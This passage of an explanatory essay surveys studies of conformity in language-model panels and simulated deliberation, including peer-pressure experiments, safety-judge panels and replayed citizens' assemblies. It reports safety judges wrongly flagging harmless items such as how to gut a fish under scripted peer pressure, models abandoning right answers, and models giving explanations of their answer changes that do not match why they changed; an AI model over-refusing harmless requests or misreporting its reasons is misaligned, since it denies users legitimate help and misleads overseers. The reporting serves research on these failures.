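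Suppose a hundred modelled judges vote on the earplug message, and a vote is right if it matches what most of the forty households would say. Sixty judges are right at first. During the discussion, 20% of the judges who were right and 30% of those who were wrong change their votes.

| | Right afterwards | Wrong afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Wrong at first | 12 | 28 | 40 |
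| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Twenty-four judges switched their votes, and the panel is exactly as accurate as before. A wrong judge was more likely to switch than a right one, but more judges were right to begin with, so equal numbers switched in each direction.

If *p* is the share of judges who are right, *h* the harmful rate and *b* the beneficial rate, a round of discussion changes the share by

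(1 − p)b − ph

which is zero when p = b / (b + h). Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, derives this threshold for multi-agent debate. Here it is 0.3 / 0.5, or 60%. With the same two rates, a panel that starts at 80% falls to 70%, and one that starts at 40% rises to 50%. Further rounds bring both closer to 60%. The same discussion can therefore help weak judges and harm strong ones, and a count of corrected mistakes says little unless a count of new mistakes comes with it.

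### Asch's experiment with models

In 1951 the psychologist Solomon Asch reported an experiment in which people judged the length of lines after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. The task was easy, yet participants went along with the actors in about 32% of these trials. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) compares its models with this human figure.

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, built BenchForm, a test of conformity in language models with 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions. Six other agents answer each question before the model does. The researchers tested 11 models, all now old, and reported averages across the largest model in each of five series. When the six agents agreed on a wrong answer, these five models abandoned an average of 23.5% of the answers they had got right alone. The rate ranged from 10.0% for Llama 3.1 405B to 39.7%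 for Gemma 2 27B. When the agents had answered earlier questions correctly before agreeing on a wrong answer, the average rose to 31.3%.

The highest average, 47.2%, came from the opposite arrangement, in which the six agents were wrong on earlier questions and then all gave the right answer. The models moved away from that answer. Weng and colleagues count this as conformity, though the models were rejecting the group. In both arrangements, the peers' track record influenced answers to a question that the models could already answer alone.

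These rates include every question that a model got right alone and wrong with peers, so some of the answers might have changed even without peers.

### Asking again, and repeating an answer

In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) separated changes of answer due to instability from those due to influence. They asked six small open models questions from seven sets, inserted a block of text after each first answer, and asked the question again.

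| Text between the two answers | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders, such as to review the question | 19.7% |
| Six lines asserting a wrong answer, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same six lines, labelled "Person 1" and so on | 57.4% |
| Six named peers giving that answer conversationally | 66.8% |
| A panel of expert professors giving that answer | 79.4% |

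Most of the apparent peer pressure here did not depend on peers, since bare lines of text swayed the models about as much as named people did. Only the expert panel clearly swayed them more. Hu and Qu suggest that the models treat a repeated answer as evidence and give it more weight if it seems to come from a good source. In a separate test of two of the models, Hu and Qu introduced the same lines as an unrelated random string. The models still abandoned 52% of their right answers, compared with 85% or more when the lines were attributed to a person, a database or an expert.

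Some of the changes went against the inserted text. When six lines asserted the right answer, models that had already given that answer abandoned it 25.7% of the time.

Answers recur constantly in a discussion transcript, and the models were poor at telling repetition from independent support. In the two-model test, the models abandoned 74.7% of their right answers when shown six copies of one line, and 62.7% when shown six differently named speakers. If the caretaker says in every round that the reply is polite, his one opinion could count as much as those of several neighbours.

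Right answers spread about as easily as wrong ones in this experiment. Six unattributed lines asserting the right answer corrected 63.1% of wrong first answers, while lines asserting a wrong answer overturned 66.5% of right ones. Qu and colleagues, however, concluded from tests of four small models that models are much easier to mislead than to correct. Compared with a divided group, unanimous wrong peers raised the harmful rate from 15.6% to 62.9%, and unanimous right peers raised the beneficial rate from 32.7% to 51.5%.

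Part of that difference comes from the comparison group, in which three of the six peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. This group already favoured the right answer, so unanimous agreement on it could add less. Qu and colleagues also note that a question a model gets wrong on its own is probably harder, and that the peers gave no reasons for their answers. An answer without reasons, they suggest, may be enough to make a model doubt a right answer but not to show it why a wrong one is wrong.

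The average also combines models that behaved very differently. Qwen2.5-7B followed unanimous peers almost every time, giving up 95.5% of its right answers and correcting 98.2% of its wrong ones. Gemma 2 9B mostly kept its answers, giving up 18.4% of the right ones and correcting 5.0% of the wrong ones. Neither model was good at distinguishing when its peers were right from when they were wrong.

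### One message in front of a whole panel

A majority vote is supposed to protect a panel from its members' errors. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, tested whether it still does when every judge reads the same misleading message. Six open models judged whether items from six collections were unsafe. The harmless items included questions such as how to gut a fish.

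When judging alone, the average model wrongly flagged 36.4% of harmless items, and the panel, a majority vote of the six models, flagged 21.6%. In a second reading, with six simulated peers present who declined to comment, these rates rose to 56.5% for the average model and 43.0% for the panel. When all six peers called the item unsafe, the average model flagged 87.5% of harmless items and the panel flagged all of them.

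The vote failed because the message had already made nearly every judge worse. By Condorcet's arithmetic, when each judge is usually wrong, a majority is even more likely to be wrong than a single judge. If each of six judges is wrong 87.5% of the time, at least four will be wrong together about 97% of the time, even if they err independently.

The judges were also more easily swayed toward calling an item unsafe than toward calling it safe. When their peers disagreed with them, judges that had considered an item safe switched 75.3% of the time, while those that had considered it unsafe switched 16.8% of the time. If modelled neighbours behave similarly, objections will spread through a discussion faster than approvals, and the father's messages will become more timid again. But a model that readily flags content as unsafe may not be as quick to call a reply tactless.

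A smaller test of four OpenAI models gave no clear trend. Depending on the collection, the peers overturned 78 to 95% of GPT-4o mini's correct "safe" verdicts, 8 to 20% of GPT-4.1 mini's, and 12 to 58% of the newer GPT-5.4 mini's. All the peers were scripted and spoke once, so the experiment measures how easily one shared message can move a panel, not how often real discussions go wrong.

### Uncertainty and the size of the majority

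Models conform most when they have little to check an answer against. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) showed 23 open models the same wrong answer from four peers. The models abandoned 22.8% of their right answers on a broad test of academic knowledge, 54.8% on hard science questions, and 71.0% when they had to recall obscure facts without answer options. At least 83% of the abandoned answers changed to the peers' answer, so instability alone does not explain the changes. Within the academic test, models conformed less in subjects they knew well (a correlation of −0.92 across 57 subjects). Model size did not predict how much a model conformed.

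Some of the answers the models gave up were probably lucky guesses. Hussain and Nielbo therefore looked at answers that a model had kept when one peer gave a wrong answer, because the model was more likely to know these. The group of four still overturned 14.7% of them on the academic test.

Current frontier models show a similar pattern. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) asked six of them to fill a blank in each of ten sentences, a hundred times per sentence, to measure how often each model used each word. The model then chose between two words, first alone and then after reading that other participants had all picked the one it favoured less. When the model had used both words unprompted, reading that ten participants had picked the less favoured one made it choose that word more often, by an average of 49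 percentage points, ranging from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The shift was 30 points towards a word that the model had never used but that meant nearly the same as its favourite, and zero towards one with a very different meaning.

This result is reassuring about absurd answers but worrying for questions of value. A modelled neighbour asked about the earplug message might well say "post it" on one run and "hold it back" on another, because there are reasons for each. The frontier models were easiest to move when they were in this position.

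Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity*, measured whether models give other people's choices more weight than they deserve. Nine models each received one private clue and the decisions of up to three advisers, with every source equally reliable. A perfect reasoner would give each source a weight of 1. In a legal task where every source was right only 55% of the time, the models gave the advisers' decisions a weight above 1.55 and their own clue a weight of 0.81. In a medical task and an investment task, where sources were right about 67% and 70% of the time respectively, they gave every source too little weight. The tasks differed in subject as well as reliability, so the subject may explain part of the difference. But the legal result is what one would expect from judges prone to information cascades.

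The safety panel is the exception. Its judges switched their verdicts on 85.7% of the harmless items they had rated 0 out of 10 for harm, but on only 65.0% of those they had rated higher. So a confident rating does not guarantee that a judge will keep its verdict.

Larger groups of peers usually persuade models more, but the effect levels off. In the fill-in-the-blank test, one participant shifted the choice between familiar words by 22 points, and the shift changed little between five participants and ten. On the obscure facts, one correct dissenter in a wrong group reduced how often models gave in from 71.0% to 54.9%. A dissenter with a different wrong answer made almost no difference, so the models seem to have benefited more from what the dissenter said than from the group no longer being unanimous.

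### Giving in without losing the premise

*Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) examined the internal states of models as they changed their answers under peer pressure. The questions had an unstated middle step. For example, answering "What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located?" requires identifying the country as Spain. After the model correctly answered Madrid, three scripted peers all said Rome.

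Llama 3.1 8B gave in on 90% of questions, Qwen3.6-27B on 39%, Gemma 4 E4B on 25% and Qwen3.5-4B on 8%. As each model began its second answer, Ni and Zou used a Jacobian lens, which estimates which words a model's internal activity is leading towards. They recorded how often "Spain" was among the top 100 candidates, out of well over 100,000, and subtracted the rate for an unrelated country.

When Qwen3.5-4B changed its answer under pressure, the original premise was present 85 percentage points more often than the unrelated one. The difference was 22 points for Qwen3.6-27B, 24 for Gemma and only 3 for Llama. So three of the models could answer "Rome" while still representing Spain, whose capital is Madrid.

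This does not prove a hidden belief, because the original question is still in front of the model, which can work out "Spain" again without using it to choose an answer. When Ni and Zou artificially strengthened the signal for the original premise, the original answer returned in the two Qwen models but not in Gemma. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that a model has adopted the majority's view of the question when it changes its vote.

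Ni and Zou found a much larger effect when they hid Qwen3.5-4B's own first answer in the transcript. The model gave in on 89% of questions instead of 8%. In a simulated discussion, it may therefore matter a great deal whether the nurse can see how she first voted.

Asking a model why it changed its answer is not a reliable way to find out. Weng and colleagues questioned two models about 514 cases in which they had conformed to their peers' answers. Llama 3 70B's explanations cited the peers' influence in 160 of 254 cases, while Qwen2 72B's did so in only 7 of 260. Both models had been shown the peers' answers, so the difference is better evidence of how the models explain themselves than of why they changed their answers.

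### Panels that have read a debate

Most of these experiments paired one model with invented peers. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared voting with discussion in real panels of people and real panels of models, using 507 judgments by people and more than 75,000 by models.

Each judge first chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological topic, such as supersonic aircraft or mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The judge then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one of the statements, and chose again. Finally, some judges discussed the question among themselves, while the researchers combined others' answers by a vote. About half the judges started with a true general belief about the topic and half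 with a false one. The human judges already held these beliefs, but the researchers wrote them into the prompts for most of the models.

Individual accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read the debate, but did not improve among people who instead questioned a single AI adviser assigned to defend one of the statements. The table gives the percentage of right answers for panels, counting the group's decision in the rows for votes and each member's own answer in the rows for discussion.

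| Panel | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, majority vote | 43.1 | 62.5 | no discussion |
| People, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8 | 65.3 | no discussion |
| People, discussion | 52.0 | 63.0 | 62.2 |
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, majority vote | 50.5 | 53.8 | no discussion |
| Three copies, vote weighted by confidence | 52.5 | 55.3 | no discussion |
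| Seven copies, discussion | 50.5 | 50.9 | 48.1 |
| Seven judges on mixed models, discussion | 61.3 | 58.3 | 64.3 |

People did best with the weighted vote, but most of its gain came from the debate. Carro and colleagues calculated the votes from people's individual answers, which were right 61.3% of the time after the debate. A majority vote raised this by about one percentage point, and weighting votes by confidence raised it by about four. Weighting could help because more confident answers were more accurate. Those given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right 74.0% of the time. Talking for three to ten minutes, in rooms of two to four participants with a neutral coordinator, added nothing to the gain from the debate.

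For models, neither kind of vote brought a significant gain, and seven judges did not do significantly better than three. The design is a good test of whether panels follow arguments or majorities, because a true belief had a majority of one in half the panels and a false belief did in the other half. A panel that simply followed its majority would be right about half the time, so it could do better only by responding to the arguments, which the panels of copies mostly did not do.

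On panels of three copies of a model, judges in the minority changed their votes 25.1% of the time during the discussion after the debate, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, minority judges switched 53.8% of the time, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Most of that loss came from panels where the majority held the true belief, whose accuracy dropped from 92.6% to 81.9%.

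Carro and colleagues then compared minority judges who were right with those who were wrong. Judges in both groups faced the same number of opponents, so if reasons changed their votes, more of those who were wrong should have switched.

| Panel | Right minority judges who gave up the right answer | Wrong minority judges who adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies | 16.5% | 8.6% |
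| Three mixed judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven mixed judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Among copies, the judges who were right had been more confident than those who were wrong, but they gave way more often. Among mixed judges, those who were wrong gave way more often. The reversal was statistically clear for panels of seven but not for panels of three. The gap among copies is also uncertain, because it was not significant once the analysis controlled for confidence.

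Other features of the design limit what the reversal shows. The mixed judges ran on five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but they also had different demographic personas, so either difference could explain the reversal. The judges had instructions both to answer from an assigned point of view and to revise it for good reasons, so a judge that changed sides may have been resolving that conflict. The study also doesn't compare the mixed judges' discussion with a vote among them. Discussion raised the accuracy of individual members from 58.3% to 64.3%, but a simple majority vote by the same seven judges might have done as well.

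### Why discussion helps some panels and not others

Some studies do find that discussion helps, particularly among different models. In the chat-room experiments of Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues, groups of three different models gained from talking, while groups of copies of one model did not. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) reports that a team of two different small models, trained to make use of debate, scored 5.0 points higher after discussion and improved on all four tests. In a review of earlier studies, Ferreira and colleagues found that using different models was the factor most consistently associated with success.

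Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that if all agents start with the same evidence, exchanging messages cannot add information about the answer. This is a mathematical reason to expect little from copies of the same model. But the proof concerns an ideal reader that has extracted everything from the evidence, and real models can still learn from a message that mentions something they missed. A copy has probably missed the same things, while a model from another company is more likely to have noticed them.

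But mixing models is not enough. In the equal-cost comparison by Ferreira and colleagues, mixed teams did slightly worse when they debated than when they voted. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) concludes that mixed teams rarely beat the best team of copies. In one of its comparisons, mixed teams that debated scored 72.9%, the best team of copies also scored 72.9%, and the worst scored 63.6%. In another, the scores were 61.9%, 62.6% and 29.3%. Mixing may therefore still help a designer who doesn't know which model is best to avoid the lowest scores.

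Private information doesn't guarantee a gain either. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran one open model on puzzles that divide the evidence among the agents, like those that Stasser and Titus gave to students. Debate did better than a vote with a smaller budget but scored below chance on four-option questions. It also did worse than a control in which the messages didn't match the question. To benefit from private information, agents have to mention what they alone know and the others have to understand why it matters, and this model evidently did too little of either.

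There is only weak evidence that the failures occur because experiments share answers without reasons. When Hussain and Nielbo added a one-line reason to the wrong peers' answers, models conformed slightly more often, by about two points on the academic test, so a reason can make a bad answer more persuasive. Bertalanič and Fortuna let ten copies of a small model read one another's reasoning, and in some settings up to 85.5% of agents adopted the most common answer. Copies that reread only their own work did as well or better. The chat-room groups that gained from discussion exchanged messages of about seven words, which left little room for reasons.

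Whether a model can check the reason it is given seems to matter more. Ni and Zou found that peers rarely persuaded models with reasoning such as correctly placing the Sagrada Familia in Spain and then naming Rome as Spain's capital. Three of the four models gave in on 8% of questions or fewer, and Gemma gave in on 24%. In Hussain and Nielbo's study, models that worked through a problem before answering kept more right answers and accepted more right corrections in subjects such as mathematics, where they could derive the answer. Working through the problem did not reliably change either rate in subjects that depend on recall.

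Choi and colleagues found that a plain vote had its largest advantage over debate on arithmetic and school mathematics, perhaps because separate attempts already capture most of the gain, so mathematics isn't necessarily the best use for discussion. The form of the answer may also matter, since the chat-room groups could compromise on a number, while Carro and colleagues' judges had to choose between two statements.

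Forced consensus clearly harmed the panels that Carro and colleagues studied, which were made up of copies of one model. It isn't always harmful, because the chat-room models were also told to agree and became more accurate. The chat-room groups combined different models, answered on a scale, and gave a private answer afterwards. No experiment here varies these features one at a time, so we can't tell which of them prevented the harm.

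The difference between copies of one model and mixed models has the best support, because it appears within two experiments that otherwise used the same procedure. If all five neighbours run on one model and only the nurse objects, the others have no independent way to check what she says about her alarm. In Carro and colleagues' panels of three copies, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up about a quarter of the time, even though the panel did not have to agree.

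## Whether simulated groups change their minds as human groups do

People conform too. Suppose the real caretaker would give way if three neighbours disagreed with him. A simulation in which he gives way to three simulated neighbours is then accurate, whether or not their reasons were good. So a simulated discussion can be a good forecast of what people would think after talking, even if it is a poor way to find the right answer. For the forecast to be good, the simulation has to move opinions in the same direction as real discussion does, and about as far. Leike wanted to check this by running real mini-publics on the same questions, and researchers have since made several such comparisons.

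A forecast can be wrong because the personas start with the wrong opinions or react wrongly to what they read, and these errors affect separate votes as much as discussion. It can also be wrong because exchanging messages leads reasonable personas to conclusions that people wouldn't reach. This second problem arises only in discussion. A no-peer control helps to distinguish the two sources of error. The experimenter reruns the discussion but hides each agent's messages from the others, so any change that still happens can't come from the exchange.

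### Before anyone speaks

Jang and colleagues put eight policy questions, each with two positions, to 640 Korean personas spread evenly over sex, age, education and region, and compared the answers with two national surveys of about 3,000 people each. With GPT-6-sol, the share of personas choosing the first position differed from the public's by 31 percentage points on average. For the five other models, the average difference was 23 to 31 points. The personas also tended towards unanimity. On how to help young families with housing, 98% of them chose the same position, while the public was almost evenly split.

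GPT-6-sol's personas were no better at predicting differences between groups. In 110 comparisons of the kind "women favour this more than men do", they got the direction right in 49 and wrong in 51, with 10 ties. Giving them a full life story worked no better than giving them four demographic facts. The average error was 31 points with the life story, 30 with the four facts, and 41 with no persona.

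Those personas were fictional, but personas built from real records have similar faults. Peng and colleagues compared the people they had modelled with their digital twins, as they call the models, on 164 outcomes in 19 new studies. They describe five distortions:

- **Too little individuality.** The twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.
- **Stereotyping.** On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answer differed by 0.13 on average from that of a persona built from demographics alone, and by 0.25 from the answer of the person it represented.
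- **Uneven accuracy.** Twins did better for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.
- **Slanted opinions.** Twins trusted other people more than their humans did, for example, and were readier to accept hiring by algorithm.
- **Too much knowledge and logic.** Twins knew facts that their humans did not, and more often chose the answer that a careful reasoner would give.

On a typical outcome, the twins' average differed from the people's average by about a third of a standard deviation. Peng and colleagues calculate that one would expect roughly the same error from averaging ten real people. If the modelled neighbours were no more accurate, the assistant could learn as much about the building's average reaction by asking ten of the forty households.

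All of these faults can occur without discussion, so separate voting does not reduce them. The lack of variety is a particular problem for the earplug message, because the most important answer there is the nurse's, which is unusual.

### A card puzzle, replayed

The psychologist Peter Wason devised a puzzle that most people get wrong. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show, for example, A, K, 4 and 7. The task is to pick the cards you must turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Many people pick the 4, but no letter behind it could break the rule.

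In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) used agents to replay 100 recorded group chats about this puzzle. In the human groups, 11% of members chose the right cards before the discussion and 33% did afterwards. Each agent was given one participant's first answer and told to reason from it and defend it. Without this step, the agents would have solved the puzzle, and the replay would have measured the model's skill. The agents did not see what the real group had said. All the agents ran on one DeepSeek model, either in an ordinary chat mode or in a reasoning mode, where the model works through a problem before it answers.

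Only 24% of the human groups ended in full agreement, compared with 86% of the simulated groups in chat mode and 96% in reasoning mode. Part of this gap comes from scoring. About a fifth of the human participants never posted, and their old answers stayed on record, which kept their groups from counting as unanimous, whereas every agent had to give a final answer. In the 45 groups where everyone posted, 51.1% of the human groups agreed fully, against 85.2% of the simulated groups in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode. Shao chose this comparison after seeing the results. A second comparison, based on the answers people had submitted, gave gaps within half a percentage point of these.

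The next table splits the agreements into right and wrong ones, as a percentage of all 100 groups. The human figures include the groups with silent members, so they understate how often people agreed.

| Groups | All chose the right cards | All chose the same wrong cards |
|---|---|---|
| People | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Chat mode | 54.0 | 32.0 |
| Chat mode, messages hidden | 26.3 | 4.7 |
| Chat mode, reworded cards | 36.7 | 43.3 |
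| Reasoning mode | 84.0 | 12.0 |
| Reasoning mode, messages hidden | 91.0 | 0 |
| Reasoning mode, reworded cards | 24.7 | 74.0 |

In chat mode, most of the excess agreement came from the agents exchanging messages. In discussions of the same fixed length, 87% of the groups ended with identical answers when the agents could see one another's messages, compared with 31% when they couldn't. The 31% was lower than the share among groups of people who had talked.

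In reasoning mode, 91% of the groups agreed even with the messages hidden, always on the right cards, because the agents dropped the answers they were supposed to defend and solved the puzzle separately. In the ordinary reasoning runs, only 17% of the agents kept their assigned answer throughout. The agents were too logical, as Peng and colleagues found their twins to be, and this would spoil a separate vote in the same way. Talking did a little harm, since with the messages visible for the same length of time, all the groups agreed, but 11.7% of them agreed on wrong cards.

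Shao also reworded the puzzle, keeping the logic but replacing the letters and numbers with the words maple, birch, lantern and candle. In reasoning mode the groups still agreed 98.7% of the time, but wrong consensus rose from 12% to 74%. The model may have done better on the classic puzzle because it already knew it, but the new rule was also less natural, which could have made the reworded version harder. Shao didn't run the reworded puzzle with the messages hidden, so the agents may have talked one another into the wrong cards or each chosen them independently. An assistant that saw only the final votes would have found near-unanimity in both versions.

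The agents were also too talkative. They could pass on any turn, yet only 0.2% of them stayed silent throughout, compared with 20% of the people. In the building's group chat, most of the forty households would probably read the exchange and write nothing, so nobody would know about their objections or answer them.

### Opinions instead of puzzles

Unlike a puzzle, most questions about the neighbours have no correct answer for a group to converge on. *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compared people with agents on 107 contested statements, such as "Euthanasia can be justified." After dropping incomplete or off-topic sessions, the researchers had data from 2,788 Americans in 697 groups of four. Each person privately rated a statement from 1 to 6, chatted for four minutes with each of the other three, and rated it again. Agents built from the same people's demographics, first ratings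 and reasons then held the same conversations. The agents' opinions converged more than the people's had, unless the researchers had trained the agents for the task.

Other evidence points to the opposite error, with simulated groups converging too little. Shao ran a second study on a classroom discussion of AI in hiring, with 20 people in five groups. Participants who had looked for jobs and those who had not started far apart, but closed about three quarters of the gap. In two of three versions of the simulation, the agents closed only about a third as much of the gap as the people did. With so few people, this result is only suggestive.

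*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reports on 1,980 five-agent discussions of 12 topics that real citizens' assemblies had debated. The simulated groups began with about a third of the variety of opinion found in the human assemblies. The human participants' opinions then converged, while the agents' opinions diverged. Giving the agents personas did not reproduce the human pattern.

These results may be compatible. The agents in the *DEBATE* study and in the card puzzle started from real participants' differing answers, so they could converge a good deal, whereas Flechtner's agents were nearly alike at the outset and could hardly get closer. How much simulated agents converge may therefore depend as much on which agents the designer chooses as on how they talk.

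Flechtner also used a measure that doesn't depend on agreement, the Deliberative Reason Index. Participants rate a list of considerations and rank some policies. For each pair of participants, the index takes the correlation between their ratings and the correlation between their rankings, and asks how far apart those two numbers are:

index = 1 − 2 × (average gap between the two correlations)

Suppose the nurse and the student weigh sleep, courtesy and noise similarly, with a correlation of 0.8, but their rankings of what to do correlate at only 0.2. The gap is 0.6, and the pair scores −0.2. If a discussion raises the correlation between their rankings to 0.7, the pair scores 0.8. Two neighbours who disagree as much about the considerations as about the policies would also score well, because their preferences would fit their reasons.

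This index reliably rises in successful human assemblies. In the simulated ones it rose only a little, mainly on practical questions and less on ethically contested ones. Yet the agents' conversation scored about as well as people's for courtesy and justification. Language models can easily write polite, well-argued transcripts, so a designer can learn little from them about whether the agents have connected their reasons to their votes.

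### The Korean rooms without the peers

The discussions that Jang and colleagues ran after their survey are the clearest test of what talking contributes. Each discussion had six personas, three on each side of a question, and followed the three-round protocol described earlier. By the end, 41 to 50% of the personas had changed sides, depending on the model. On six of the seven questions that had enough personas on both sides, the even split became a clear majority.

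The researchers then reran the rooms as monologues, in which every agent wrote its three contributions as before but saw only its own earlier ones. Between 39 and 44% of agents changed sides. In five of the six models, the average number of agents who ended on one side differed from the discussion result by no more than half an agent out of six. With GPT-6-sol, the rooms on environmental priorities finished with an average of 5.70 agents on one side in both conditions. On childcare and education, the average was 5.55 after discussion and 5.80 after monologues.

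The direction of movement helps to explain why so many agents changed their minds alone. On most of the questions, nearly all of a model's personas favour one side, so an evenly split group of six contains three agents who gave an unusual answer. If those three return to the usual answer, the vote becomes six to nil without any persuasion. On six of the seven questions, groups ended close together whether they started unanimous for one side, unanimous for the other, or evenly split. They ended on the side that most personas had chosen in the survey. On five of the seven questions, the real public's opinion lay outside the range where the groups ended.

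When the agents voted again without writing anything, 16% of GPT-6-sol's answers changed, but the rooms stayed close to three against three. So the drift came mostly from the writing. A sealed monologue is in effect a separate vote with three short essays before it, so an assistant can't avoid the drift just by keeping the judges apart. Taking their first answers may work better.

Peers still had some influence. When Jang and colleagues compared individual rooms, the difference between a discussion and a monologue was about a third of an agent larger than the difference between two runs of the same monologue. Most of this extra difference came from the one question that divided the personas from the start: whether to protect the environment through penalties or voluntary effort. Peers can have more influence when a model has no strong usual answer.

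One line in the prompt had a far larger effect than the peers did. When the first-round prompt reminded each agent which side it had chosen, the share that changed sides fell from 48% to zero in GPT-6-sol, and from 40–49% to 1–15% in the other models. The reminder seems to work through what the agent then writes. In a further test, agents argued for an assigned side in an opening statement. None changed sides when they could see their own statements at the final vote, but 47% did when those statements were hidden. Hiding the statements of a peer on the same side made no difference. Ni and Zou's model also gave in far more often when it could no longer see its own first answer.

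An assistant could therefore get a panel in which half the neighbours change their minds or one in which nobody does, depending on whether its designer included that line. The transcripts would not reveal the problem. Two AI judges scored the discussions on justification, respect and how well speakers answered one another, and they rated rooms in which no agent moved at least as highly as rooms with plenty of movement.

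### Why peers mattered in one study and hardly at all in the other

Hiding the messages cut full agreement on the card puzzle from 87% to 31% in chat mode, but it barely changed where the Korean rooms ended up. One reason is that the card puzzle has 16 possible answers, since each of four cards can be in or out. Agents working separately will often choose different answers, and they need to see one another's to settle on the same one. The Korean questions had only two options, so if a model strongly favours one of them, its agents will nearly all agree without any contact.

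The two studies also measured different things. Shao counted the groups whose members all gave identical answers, a measure that is sensitive to coordination within a group. Jang and colleagues mainly compared the average number of agents on each side, which could stay the same if discussion moved some groups one way and some the other.

The starting instructions differed too. Shao's agents were told to defend their first answers, so many of them kept disagreeing until they read something that changed their minds. The Korean agents normally got no reminder of their first vote, and their votes changed even without discussion. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Korean agents who did get a reminder hardly changed their votes even in discussion. Another reason may be that a speaker can support an answer to a puzzle, unlike a position on a policy question, with a short argument that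 the listener can check.

Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, offer a mathematical account that fits this pattern. Older models of opinion change have each person move towards the average of their neighbours, sometimes with a pull back to their own first opinion. Under those rules, nobody can end up outside the range of opinions that the group started with. Yet the researchers saw language models do exactly that, so they added a pull towards a hidden belief of the model's own, the anchor:

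new opinion = old − *a* × (old − neighbour's) − *b* × (old − anchor)

Say the caretaker thinks there is a 50% chance that the earplug message will be well received, and the nurse, whose answer he reads, says 30%. His model's anchor is 90%. With *a* at 0.3 and *b* at 0.34, her answer lowers his estimate by 6 points and the anchor raises it by almost 14, so he ends near 58%, even though the only answer he read was lower than his own.

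In the test, three agents diagnosed diseases from symptoms over five rounds, each reading one other agent's answers. In all three models tested, *b* was about 0.35, but the location of the anchor varied. Llama 3.1 70B's anchors were mostly far from its first answers, and a formula with an anchor explained 44% of the variation in the changes when predicting new runs, compared with about 5% for a formula without one. For gpt-oss-20b, adding the anchor made the predictions worse, and the agents behaved as if they were simply averaging.

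This was a medical task without personas, so applying its result to the Korean rooms is a guess, though it would explain them well. If all six agents run on one model with a strong view, they share an anchor far from the minority's first answers and will drift towards it whether or not they can read each other. If the anchor is weak or close to where they start, the result depends on their neighbours' influence. Depending on the question, the same panel could have the first problem, which comes from the personas, or the second, which comes from the exchange.

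### Replaying two deliberative polls

In 2017 South Korea asked a panel of citizens whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The panel answered a survey at the start, studied materials from both sides, and met for three days before a final vote. Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from real respondents' first-survey records, which gave age, sex, province, occupation and party. They matched the agents to the panel's initial mix of opinions. The agents read short summaries of each side's arguments and discussed the question in groups of six. The table shows the percentage in favour of resuming, among those who chose a side.

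| | Before information | After reading | After discussion | After monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

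The real panel recommended resuming, but all six simulated panels ended with a majority for stopping. They had mostly gone wrong before the discussion began. Five of the six started with support for resuming significantly different from the real panel's, and reading the summaries lowered support in five of them while the real panel's rose. The discussion then moved some models by up to 18 points. Monologues again produced similar results, differing from the discussion's by at most 9 points.

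Lack of knowledge can't explain why the models missed the result, since all six named the panel's real recommendation when the researchers asked them directly. Giving the plant a fictional name didn't bring the simulations much closer to the panel. Where two groups of real respondents, such as supporters of different parties, differed by more than five points, the models still usually identified which group was more in favour of resuming.

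The comparison is slightly unfair to the agents because the real session had expert presentations, questions and moderators, while the agents had only a few paragraphs. The panel's line is also flat even though many members changed position, with the undecided share falling from 35.8% at the start to 3.3% at the end. The committee released no individual records from the later surveys, so nobody can compare the agents' changes with those of the people they represented.

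In a follow-up test, each agent read an argument against its own position. When the argument was labelled as the agent's own from its last turn, 93% of GPT-6-sol's agents switched sides. The share was 74% with no label, 34% with an expert's label, and 18% with another participant's label. All six models switched less often when the argument was labelled as another participant's than when it had no label. In Hu and Qu's experiments, by contrast, named peers had about as much effect as unattributed text, and experts had more. Those models had no personas and were answering questions with a known answer, so the results may not carry over to a panel of citizens.

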